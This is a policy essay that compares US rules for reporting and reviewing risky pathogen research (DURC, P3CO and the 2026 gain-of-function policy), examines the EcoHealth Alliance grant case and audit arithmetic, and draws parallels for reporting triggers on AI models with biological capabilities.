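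All these policies applied to outcomes that were "reasonably anticipated", but only the 2024 policy explained the phrase. Experts in the field had to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be highly confident, but outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so two experts could agree that the chance was 2 percent and disagree about whether that was trivial.

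Because a longer list needs more upkeep, the government put the full list of agents, with examples of experiments that should require review, in separate guidance that officials could revise more often than the policy. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) excerpts a *Science* article that described the new rules as broader than the old ones but narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

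### Seven outcomes and a test of consequences

The U.S. Government dropped its list of agents in the July 2026 policy, which applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing or damage food, water, equipment or natural resources. Research with such an agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also result in "significant negative societal consequences".

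The outcomes are close to the effects listed in 2012, with a few changes. The exception for work on immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification is gone, though reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures. The outcomes now include recreating any extinct agent and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life.

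Many ordinary experiments change what a microbe can infect or which drugs work against it, so whether an experiment is covered depends mostly on the phrase about consequences. The policy defines such a consequence as an event with substantially negative effects on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An information hazard can also count. The policy sets no minimum for the number of admissions or the size of the loss.

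The wording on probability is just as important, because it separates banned work from permitted work. Work with a substantial risk of a listed outcome cannot receive federal money, but work that "could potentially" lead to one may receive it once an independent board confirms that the ban does not cover the work. The policy explains "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, the same wording the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk". Scientists must therefore decide whether a risk is trivial, non-trivial or substantial with little guidance on where the boundaries lie.

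| Policy | Agents | Effects | Further judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven | Could others directly misapply the results, with broad consequences? |
| P3CO, 2017 | Any pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Is it a credible source of a future pandemic, and do the benefits justify the risks? |
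| Category 1, 2024 | Select agents and most other high-risk pathogens | Nine | Could others misuse the results with little or no modification? |
| Category 2, 2024 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential | Four | Might the result significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security? |
| Dangerous gain-of-function, 2026 | Any harmful biological agent or toxin | Seven | Could the work have significant negative societal consequences? |

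The government dropped the list and gained a 2026 definition that could cover the mousepox experiment. Mousepox causes disease in an animal, the altered virus overcame a vaccine, and the published method might be an information hazard. But reviewers would still have to decide how serious that hazard was. Critics of the paper and the National Research Council reached opposite conclusions about this after publication, and a scientist applying for a grant would have to predict how serious the hazard would be.

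### How scientists and officials received the 2026 wording

In a July 28 statement quoted in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the federal government's first "explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research" and called the new framework comprehensive and risk-based. Supporters see its breadth as an advantage because a scientist cannot avoid review by choosing an organism that nobody thought to list.

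Marc Lipsitch, one of the epidemiologists who estimated the risk of laboratory infections during the H5N1 debate, has long argued for stricter rules. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Several experts had already criticized the wording of President Trump's May 2025 order for the new policy as vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, although Lipsitch gave the order cautious support.

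Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, was harsher. She told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. Her criticism carries some weight because she does not oppose every such rule. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quoted her in *The New York Times* as "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy, which seemed to her designed to be used carefully, without discouraging needed research.

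A Chinese translation of Reardon's *Science* article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), includes more of Gronvall's reasoning. She points out that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. The article also describes a fear at the American Society for Microbiology that broad reporting duties combined with heavy penalties will push scientists away from valuable work. Researchers could lose federal funding for years if they wrongly decide that a project is safe, but they can avoid any penalty by dropping borderline projects.

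The projects that officials have already stopped are the best evidence of how they apply broad wording. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025 because it considered them dangerous gain-of-function research, and it said after the new policy came out that they would stay paused. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually regard it as a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the others study only the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and do not use a pathogen directly. NIH has since paused at least a few more projects.

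The 2024 policy had expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list, but officials applying the general description of danger in the 2025 order paused research on it. The new review board may read the 2026 definition differently. A defender of the pauses could also argue that the list was wrong, because a treatment-resistant strain of tuberculosis would be a serious threat to health even if it spread slowly.

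Other critics doubted that the government needed a new rule. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that money should go into safe facilities and training. Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The mousepox case suggests one such gap, but it does not show that filling it required a definition this broad.

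Changing the trigger also burdens researchers. The University of Georgia's information sheet for researchers, *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, lists both the 2024 policy and the 2025 order as having taken effect. Scientists there had to consider three overlapping categories of risky work at once. Under the 2026 policy, funding agencies were supposed to give institutions common review standards by mid-November 2026.

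### Research that stays on a computer

The 2026 policy allows federal money to pay for building biological models and software, and even for using them to design new forms of biological agents. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify such an agent, the full policy applies. The only exception is work involving entities of concern, a category that covers research in certain foreign countries and research abroad by listed institutions or individuals. The policy bans this work even when it is purely computational.

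In 2013, two commenters on the draft institutional policy asked OSTP to include computer experiments, but OSTP left these out of the final 2014 version. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to review any computational model that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin, regardless of who funded the model. The 2026 policy instead has OSTP convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

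The exemption has a practical basis, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and most computational biology is harmless. But a file is easier to copy than a virus, and the policy includes information hazards among the consequences that can make laboratory research dangerous. Developers have no specific duty to tell the government if their software can design a new pathogen, even though a scientist who plans to make one needs a review.

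### Attempts to write triggers for AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, rewrote the seven DURC effects for large language models. Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences became helping with disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Disrupting immunity became outpacing the tools that check facts or identify machine-made text. A change in host range became an increase in the range of people able to misuse a model as models become cheaper to reproduce. Recreating an extinct pathogen became acquiring abilities that lead to new kinds of harm.

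They concluded that research on language models and other generative AI could count as DURC. Almost any capable language model would meet several of the categories, so they are a poor trigger for reports. In biology, the seven effects were combined with a list of 15 agents and a further judgement, which left only a handful of projects. The AI version has no comparable filter. Some of its parallels are also loose, such as the one between the number of people who can afford to copy a model and the number of species a virus can infect.

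Grinbaum and Adomaitis valued the DURC label largely for its political effect, as a sign that society takes the technology seriously, and did not intend the categories as a legal threshold. They recommended standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testing for unintended harm, and publication of the results. They also recognised two weaknesses in their model. Biologists had struggled to apply official terms such as "credible" and "plausible" in their daily work, and rules that rely on government grants have little influence over privately funded AI companies.

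A later proposal, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), is easier to turn into a test. It covers models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and matches each category of the 2024 policy with a capability an AI model might have. At the time of writing, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of these capabilities, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. Other researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules on computers.

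Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to organise tests around what a model can do rather than around named pathogens. Biotechnology increasingly uses parts of organisms to give other organisms new traits, so an organism's name is a weak guide to the danger. They also worry that a list makes people feel safe and less inclined to look for new threats. They would keep lists for controlling access to the organisms themselves, because inspectors need to know exactly what a laboratory may hold.

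Since nobody can test for every possible misuse, testing under this proposal would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic in humans or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. A toxin can kill many people, but it does not spread from one victim to the next. Testing should happen before release, and developers should decide in advance what result would be unacceptable and how they would respond, plans that nobody had made in the H5N1 case.

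Measurement remains difficult under the proposal. Testing whether an AI-designed virus works normally requires making it, which could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore need "peaceful proxy" tests, harmless tasks that require the same ability. The tests must also suit the model. A language model can answer written questions, whereas the biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, used an adapted version of an existing computational benchmark. Pannu and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as generic and say that experts still have to turn it into standard tests.

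### Training compute and tested capability

The US government has also used a reporting trigger that involved no judgement about biology. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. The requirement ended when the government revoked the order in January 2025. Pannu and colleagues note that developers have built genomic models above that threshold.

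A compute threshold has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a list of pathogens. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, so it can report while there is still time to change the plan, and an auditor can check the figure against records. But computation is only a rough sign of danger. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²³ operations to train, which is above the threshold. If better methods cut that to 5 × 10²², which is below it, the next developer can train a model with the same abilities and not have to report it. The developer of a large model with no dangerous abilities would still have to file a report.

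Testing a model's capabilities addresses the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. But testing can't start until there is a model to test, and a poorly designed test may miss an ability that users later discover. A rule based only on test results would also give developers a reason not to test. Regulators could combine the two triggers, much as the DURC policies combined a list with a judgement. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to test them, and to report any dangerous capabilities the tests found. This rule would still miss a small model with a dangerous speciality, unless regulators set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

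### One test result under three rules

The choice of reporting trigger can decide whether a government hears about a result. In a hypothetical test, 200 people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that requires some of the skills needed to grow a dangerous organism. Of the 100 people who have only a search engine, 20 succeed, compared with 50 of the 100 who also have an AI model. The model has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points.

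With groups this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 17 to 43 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only ten people in each group, the same percentages would have been compatible with no effect.

A list-based rule might require developers to report any model that tests show can help users produce one of 15 listed pathogens. A developer that tested its model with a harmless organism would then have nothing to report. Careful evaluators avoid dangerous organisms whenever they can, so the rule would tend to miss the results of the safest tests. To catch those results, regulators would also have to list the harmless tasks that evaluators use as stand-ins.

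Now suppose the rule is an **effects test** that requires developers to report a gain of at least 20 percentage points on an approved stand-in task. The developer has to report its gain of 30 points. If the rule instead required a report only when more than half the novices succeeded, a result of exactly 50 percent would fall just short. The rule should also say whether the measured gain or the lower end of the confidence interval counts, because the developer could argue that its interval begins at 17, below the threshold.

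Finally, suppose the rule defines what must be reported by risk, so that developers must report any model that could have significant negative societal consequences. The test result alone can't show whether a model meets this definition, because an attacker would also have to obtain the real pathogen, produce enough of it and release it. Assume that ten untrained people a year attempt an attack, that their success rate at one stage matches the test result (20 percent without the model and 50 percent with it), and that the model doesn't help with the other stages. If one reviewer puts the chance of completing those other stages at 1 percent, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year to 10 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.05, or from one in 50 years to one in 20. This reviewer would probably want a report. If another reviewer puts the chance at 0.01 percent, the increase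 is from one attack in 5,000 years to one in 2,000, which may not seem significant.

Both reviewers accept the test result and find that the model makes a successful attack 2.5 times as likely. They disagree about the untested stages. A developer can measure the gain on a stand-in task, but it usually knows less than a government about how many people are attempting an attack and how far they have got. That is a reason to base the reporting requirement on the measured effect and leave the wider judgement of risk to the officials who receive the report.

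## How researchers and institutions identify and report risky work

A reporting trigger is useful only if someone notices that a project has met it and tells the government. In US biology, that job falls first to the scientist who leads the project and then to a committee at the scientist's institution. They know the work better than any official, but they lose the most if officials stop it.

### The 2014 chain

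The US Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) took effect in September 2015. It applied to American institutions that received federal money for life sciences research and worked with any of the 15 listed agents. Reports moved through the system in this order:

1. The lead scientist told the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people, as soon as a project involved a listed agent. The scientist also gave an opinion on whether the work might have any of the seven listed effects.
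2. The committee decided whether any of the effects applied and, if so, whether the project met the full definition of DURC.
3. Within 30 days of that review, the institution notified the funding agency of every project that combined a listed agent with a listed effect, even if the committee had decided that the project was not DURC.
4. Within 90 days of finding that a project was DURC, the institution sent the agency a draft risk mitigation plan, which set out how the scientists would do the work and communicate the results safely.
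5. The agency gave a first response within 30 days and settled the plan within 60 days of receiving the draft.
6. The committee reviewed the plan at least once a year, and the institution told the agency within 30 days about any change to it.

The third step let the agency overrule a committee that had been too lenient, because the agency saw borderline projects as well as those the committee considered dangerous. At this step, the agency did not see projects in which the committee had found none of the seven effects. For those, it relied on its own checks before funding a project and when progress reports arrived.

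Scientists were not supposed to carry out DURC until the agency had approved a plan. If both sides took all the time allowed, a project could wait 150 days after the committee's decision. The policy set no deadline for that decision. The wait gave scientists a reason to hope the committee would find that their work was not DURC, and they made the first assessment themselves.

OSTP recounts that its draft asked scientists only to flag the listed agents and left the committee to assess the effects. Nine of 14 comments favoured having scientists assess the effects too. Two institutions that already worked this way said it strengthened the reviews and showed them who needed training. Four comments opposed the change because the judgement was subjective and scientists might lack the expertise to make it. OSTP adopted the change. It also dropped the idea of reviewing proposals before scientists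 submitted them, after eight of 13 comments said that much of the effort would be wasted because agencies fund only some proposals.

### The 2026 chain

The July 2026 policy brings back review before submission, which begins with the scientist's written attestation. The institution's contact officer certifies that the application is truthful, and the institution attests that the scientist has classified the project correctly. If the project might fall in the regulated category, the scientist and the committee write a short analysis of risks and benefits before applying. They prepare the full assessment and a risk mitigation plan only if an agency is considering funding the project. This partly answers the objection about wasted effort. A federal review body then examines the case.

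Scientists must keep assessing the work throughout, and their duties depend on how serious the change is. If an ordinary project might now have the potential to become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist should stop, analyse the risk with the committee and inform the agency, but has no fixed deadline. If the work may already be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and give notice within 24 hours. A scientist with a surprising result therefore has to classify it before knowing whether the 24-hour deadline applies. The policy also leaves open whether the 24 hours start with the experiment or when the scientist understands the result.

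Once a year, institutions must report relevant work funded by other sources to the agency that gives them most of their life sciences funding. The 2014 policy also covered such work, but only if it involved one of the 15 listed agents, and institutions had to notify NIH within 30 days of the committee's review. The new duty therefore covers much more research, but the government can learn of it much later.

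Anyone who breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The same maximum applies to deliberately false attestations and to failures to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research. Agencies may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. Funding agreements must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government and private whistleblowers sue people who obtain federal money by deception.

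The heavy penalties may encourage care, but they also make it risky to admit a missed report. Suppose a scientist realises in March that a result from January should have gone to the agency. Reporting it now means admitting a violation, and the policy promises no leniency. Aviation regulators and hospitals often protect people who report their own mistakes so that fear of punishment doesn't deter them.

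Institutions have been preparing for these duties with little official help. Funding agencies were supposed to issue guidance to them by November 17, 2026. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers included no such guidance and advised institutions to keep watching for it. The list was otherwise up to date and included NIH instructions from November 13 on buying synthetic DNA. Yet NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had already told all research institutions in July that they were expected to review the policy and comply with it fully.

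### How reliably people recognise risky work

The available counts come mostly from agencies. In 2014 officials found only a handful of DURC projects among a few hundred that involved listed agents, and in 2025 NIH paused 40 projects under a broader definition. These counts cover only the projects that officials considered dangerous. To learn how many dangerous projects scientists or committees missed, an outsider would have to review a sample of the work they had cleared.

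Even the government has had trouble tracking risky research. When the funding pause began in October 2014, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered, then sent some of them further letters clarifying which projects it meant. The Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which of the 36 projects first identified had stopped. It also found that HHS was the only department to set up a review process under the 2017 guidance on enhanced pathogens, and the only one to report funding such research since. Other agencies may have had no such research to report or may not have checked for it.

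Some people who commented on the 2014 policy told OSTP that institutions might lack the expertise to recognise DURC and that committees could reach different conclusions about similar work. Of 19 comments on who should identify DURC, 12 favoured existing biosafety committees, which already knew the laboratories. Commenters who doubted this approach pointed out that these committees usually worked to prevent accidents and would be new to judging possible misuse.

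Gillum and colleagues studied the problem ten years later by bringing 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to a two-day workshop in Nevada in October 2024. Participants supported the aims of the policy due to take effect in May 2025 but found it wordy and unclear about which research it covered. One said that the people responsible for applying it "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected two institutions to read the same rules differently. They also complained that federal agencies had not explained what inspections would involve or what a risk mitigation plan should contain.

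The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so the workshop cannot show how common these opinions are. It also took place before the policy was due to take effect, so participants were predicting difficulties more than describing them. But they would have had to run the system, and their complaint about unclear scope is hard to dismiss because the 2026 definition is even broader.

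Clearer wording would not remove every obstacle. Gillum and colleagues cite Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, who found that lead scientists with high standing in their institutions often resist safety requirements. A biosafety officer may find it difficult to contradict a professor who brings in large grants, yet the reporting process begins with that professor's assessment. Other work they cite suggests that scientists also ignore rules they consider badly designed or unsuited to laboratory work.

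### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

One grant had a much more exact trigger for reporting than any of the general policies, but reporting still failed. In May 2014, NIH awarded the grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied wildlife diseases, to investigate the risk of bat coronaviruses emerging in people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists built chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different coronaviruses.

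In May 2016, during the funding pause, NIH officials read EcoHealth's second annual report and asked whether the pause covered the chimeras. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) describes the correspondence. EcoHealth replied that the chimeras were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop work and tell NIH if any grew faster than certain benchmarks. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, and made a version of this offer a condition of the grant. EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with any chimera that grew more than one log (ten times) better than the virus it was built from, and send the data to two NIH officials and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

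This trigger was sensible because a laboratory can measure viral growth, and nobody has to estimate what a terrorist might do with the result. But NIH left the condition out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. NIH restored it in the 2018 notice with different wording, which compared growth with "wild type strains" and required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately, but no longer required it to stop the experiments.

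EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due at the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on August 3, 2021, after NIH had asked for it in July. NIH's reviewers concluded that one experiment had probably passed the tenfold limit. The Intercept (2023) reports that NIH told Congress in a letter that one chimera unexpectedly made mice sicker than a natural bat coronavirus did. NIH and prominent scientists have said that these experiments could not have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, because the viruses are too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2.

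EcoHealth denied breaking the condition. It disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth, and it said the experiment was the same one it had described in its fourth annual report in April 2018, so NIH already knew about it. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and thought they were probably of different experiments. NIH added that mentioning a result in an annual report does not count as immediate notice.

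The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards* (2023) sides with NIH on that last point. But the auditors found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how EcoHealth should give immediate notice, or how soon. They did not try to settle the scientific dispute. EcoHealth's version would also reflect badly on NIH. If the experiment belonged to the fourth year, it took place under the award notice from which NIH had accidentally dropped the condition, though HHS maintains that the condition still applied. NIH would also have had the result for more than three years before raising it.

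Laboratory records might have shown who was right. NIH asked EcoHealth for the original notebooks and electronic files in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth did not have them, and it forwarded the requests to Wuhan but received nothing. NIH later found that EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a required clause giving it access to the institute's records. NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan laboratory, so it depended on EcoHealth to report a dangerous result and to check it.

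NIH also failed to notice that a report was missing. Its procedures required staff to follow up within 30 days of the due date, but the auditors found no sign that anyone did so for nearly two years. During that time, NIH terminated, reinstated and then suspended the same grant amid public controversy over the Wuhan laboratory. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file on time. NIH's logs showed no lockout, and they recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 24, 2019, and July 27, 2021. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave another explanation in an October 2021 email, writing that EcoHealth assumed it no longer needed to file once NIH had renewed the grant.

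HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it in January 2025, which excludes it from most federal grants and contracts. The five-year exclusion runs from the suspension to May 14, 2029, according to HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reports that HHS also debarred Daszak for five years. HHS had already excluded the Wuhan institute for ten years.

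The HHS official who imposed this penalty cited the missed notice, the late report, the claim that the two experiments were the same, the lockout story and EcoHealth's weak efforts to obtain the notebooks, and concluded that the organisation did not value safety. EcoHealth argued that it had changed by dismissing Daszak, appointing new leaders and bringing in an independent monitor. The official replied that the changes had come too late to be convincing. The suspension came more than four and a half years after the report was due, so it could punish the failure but did nothing to control the virus.

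The tenfold limit gave the two sides a definite standard to argue about, which a phrase like "significant negative societal consequences" would not have done. But the rest of the arrangement was too weak to make the limit work. "Immediately" had no agreed meaning, a subcontractor held the raw data and nobody could compel it to hand them over, and NIH staff did not react when a required report failed to arrive. The 2026 policy fixes the first problem by setting a 24-hour deadline. It contains no numerical limit, but an agency could write one into an individual grant, as NIH did in 2016.

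### What a random audit would catch

Under the 2026 policy, the federal review body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of each year's negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work falls outside the regulated category. If it audits the full 25 percent of a large pool and the auditors make no mistakes, each false attestation has a 75 percent chance of going undetected. If scientists have submitted five false attestations, the chance that the audit misses all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. On average, it would find 1.25 of them.

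Auditors are unlikely to recognise every false statement, given the NSABB's split over Fouchier's virus. If they recognise only half of those they examine, the chance of catching any particular false statement falls to 12.5 percent, and the chance of missing all five rises to 0.875⁵, or about 51 percent. The 25 percent audit rate is also a maximum, so a year with no audits would comply with the policy.

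Funding agencies must also read the attestations for every proposal they are considering and look for risky work that the applicants did not declare, so fewer false statements should go undetected than these audit figures suggest. But audits and these reviews both examine what a scientist wrote before the work began. Neither would have caught EcoHealth's missing notice, because NIH had examined the planned experiments in 2016 and accepted them. To find an unreported result, auditors would have to compare laboratory records with the notices scientists sent.

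### Work without a federal grant

NIH could at least cut off EcoHealth's funding. It has much less power over research it doesn't fund, and two well-known experiments show how such research can bypass the oversight system.

In 2022 scientists at Boston University described a chimeric virus made by putting the Omicron variant's spike protein, the part that attaches to cells, onto an early strain of the pandemic coronavirus. The chimera killed most of the mice they infected, though the early strain killed more. NIH officials complained that nobody had told them about the plan. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them because it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work. But NIH grants had supported some of the scientists' tools, so it was debatable whether the work was independent of federal money.

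NIH had a weak case under the rules of the time. The 2014 policy covered privately funded work at universities that received federal money, but the pandemic coronavirus was not one of its 15 agents. The P3CO framework covered proposals for HHS funding, and this experiment was not part of such a proposal. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to assess such an experiment and include it in an annual report if it might be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH could still learn of it months after the scientists had finished. The ban applies only to federally funded work, so it would not stop the experiment.

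The horsepox case lay even further outside the rules. Researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada used pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier to recreate the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed no longer existed in nature. An American company, Tonix, paid for the work because it wanted to develop a vaccine. Critics objected that the same approach could help someone recreate smallpox.

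The 2014 policy applied to foreign institutions only if they received U.S. government money for work with a listed agent. It covered the revival of extinct agents only if they were on the list, and horsepox was not. U.S. policy now covers the recreation of any extinct agent, but a company and a foreign university that take no federal life sciences money still have no duty under it to report such work to anyone.

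In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the government accepts that it needs new legislation to stop all such research and funding by American organisations. It has asked a group of agencies to explore the options, including for privately funded work. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent safeguards and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The warning may influence a young biotechnology company that hopes for a federal contract, but it has little effect on companies that never intend to seek one. Gillum and colleagues report a related fear that strict conditions on grants could push risky research to places with weaker oversight, in the United States or abroad.

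### AI developers that test their own models

An AI company that evaluates its own model acts as both lead scientist and review committee. It chooses the tests, runs them, decides whether the result is dangerous and earns money if it releases the model. Biological oversight has a milder form of this conflict of interest, because a funding agency can disagree with the institution before the work goes ahead. Most leading AI developers fund their research with money from investors and customers, so no agency can object at that stage or threaten to withdraw a grant. A government could attach reporting duties to its own purchases of AI, but a company could avoid them by turning down the contract, so binding every developer would require a law.

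Such a law could be modelled on the 2014 rule that institutions report borderline cases even when they conclude that the work is not of concern. If developers told the government about every model that showed a listed ability, including those they had judged safe, officials could question that judgement before release.

The EcoHealth case also suggests details that an AI reporting rule should settle in advance. NIH changed the virus against which EcoHealth had to measure growth, so an AI rule should fix its point of comparison. Suppose a developer must report any model that raises novices' success rate on a test task by at least 20 percentage points over its previous model. Three successive models that each add 8 points would never trigger a report, although together they add 24. Measuring every model against novices without AI help would avoid this. The rule should also set a deadline in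 hours and name the office that receives the report. If an outside contractor runs the tests, the developer's contract should guarantee both the developer and the government access to the raw results, which EcoHealth could not give NIH.

Audits could be more thorough for AI than for biology, because companies release far fewer frontier models in a year than scientists submit grant proposals. A regulator with enough staff could examine every declaration that a model is safe, instead of a quarter of them. If auditors recognised only half of the false declarations they examined, the chance of missing all five would fall from 51 percent to 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, provided that their mistakes were independent. But if all the auditors relied on the same flawed test, they could miss the same dangerous ability in all five models.

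## How government panels weigh risks and benefits

Until 2017, the US government had no settled way to decide whether the most dangerous pathogen research reported to it was worth the risk. It started to develop one after it stopped funding some of the experiments.

### The 2014 pause and the Gryphon study

On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause in new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. The reasons included the H5N1 papers and two mistakes in federal laboratories that summer. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found live smallpox virus in a cold room. NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments that fell under the pause,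 according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Its report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), was more than 1,000 pages long. Gryphon concluded that nobody knew enough about human error in biological laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone. It therefore mostly estimated relative risk, meaning how much worse an accident with a modified virus would be than the same accident with a natural strain. It described the benefits without quantifying them.

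Relative risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk, but it can't show whether an experiment is safe enough. A panel might accept a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-million risk but refuse the same increase in a one-in-1,000 risk.

The NSABB (2016) met on May 24 of that year to finalise its own advice, while the pause was still in force. It found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks that might warrant extra oversight, and recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review such work before it was funded. It also wanted oversight to apply regardless of who funded the research. HHS adopted the panel in its P3CO framework of December 2017, but applied it only to research that HHS might fund. The framework ended the pause after more than three years.

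### The path of a proposal under P3CO

P3CO added a review by the health department to the ordinary process for awarding grants:

1. The funding agency decided whether a proposal it wanted to fund was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
2. If so, the agency referred the proposal to a review group of HHS officials. The department's preparedness office, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), coordinated the group.
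3. The group assessed the proposal against eight criteria and recommended whether to fund it and on what conditions.
4. The agency made the final decision and reported it to the group and to OSTP. It then wrote any conditions into the grant and checked that the scientists kept to them.

Several criteria dealt with competence, such as whether the science was sound and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident. Two others dealt more directly with the trade-off, requiring the group to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The criteria did not specify how large a benefit would justify a given risk, or how to compare a possible vaccine with a possible pandemic.

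The group's recommendation did not bind the agency. The agency could in principle fund a project the group had advised against, but it would have had to tell the White House.

### Four referrals

By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all about influenza and all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The institute had first funded two of the projects in 2013, and the pause had interrupted them. They continued after the group reviewed them in 2018. The group found the third proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, but NIH instead funded a revised version that no longer involved an enhanced pathogen.

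The total had reached four by July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed or removed parts of three projects to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth received no money. So the few proposals that reached the group did face real scrutiny. NIH told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the DURC list, but most of those would not have met P3CO's narrower definition. The comparison therefore does not show that NIH should have referred many more.

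Some of the shortage of referrals has an innocent explanation. CDC and the FDA said they did not usually fund such research, and ASPR refuses to. When the allergy institute's own committee thought a proposal needed departmental review, the institute also let researchers go through the review, remove the experiments that required it, or submit a new proposal. Removing the experiments made the research safer but did not add to the number of referrals.

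The review group could review only the proposals that funders sent it, and funders had no common standard for choosing them. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated" might mean more likely than not to some people and certain to others. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIH's allergy institute had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer a proposal if in doubt.

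U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes emails about an NIH committee that cleared coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. One member wrote that if the change involved "just one gene" it "should be OK". The emails give a rare view of how reviewers inside the agency discussed risky research, and they became public only after the campaign group sued NIH. However, a remark in an email isn't a full record of anyone's reasoning, and the group is a critic of the research.

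### The reviews of 2023 and their results

GAO judged P3CO against five criteria that it had developed for fields such as nuclear safety, where accidents are rare but can be very harmful. Under these criteria, an overseer should be able to carry out reviews, have enough expertise, be independent of those it oversees, have the power to enforce its rules, and be open with the people its work affects. GAO found shortcomings in P3CO's openness and its ability to carry out reviews. Because the standard for referral was undefined, HHS could not be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal.

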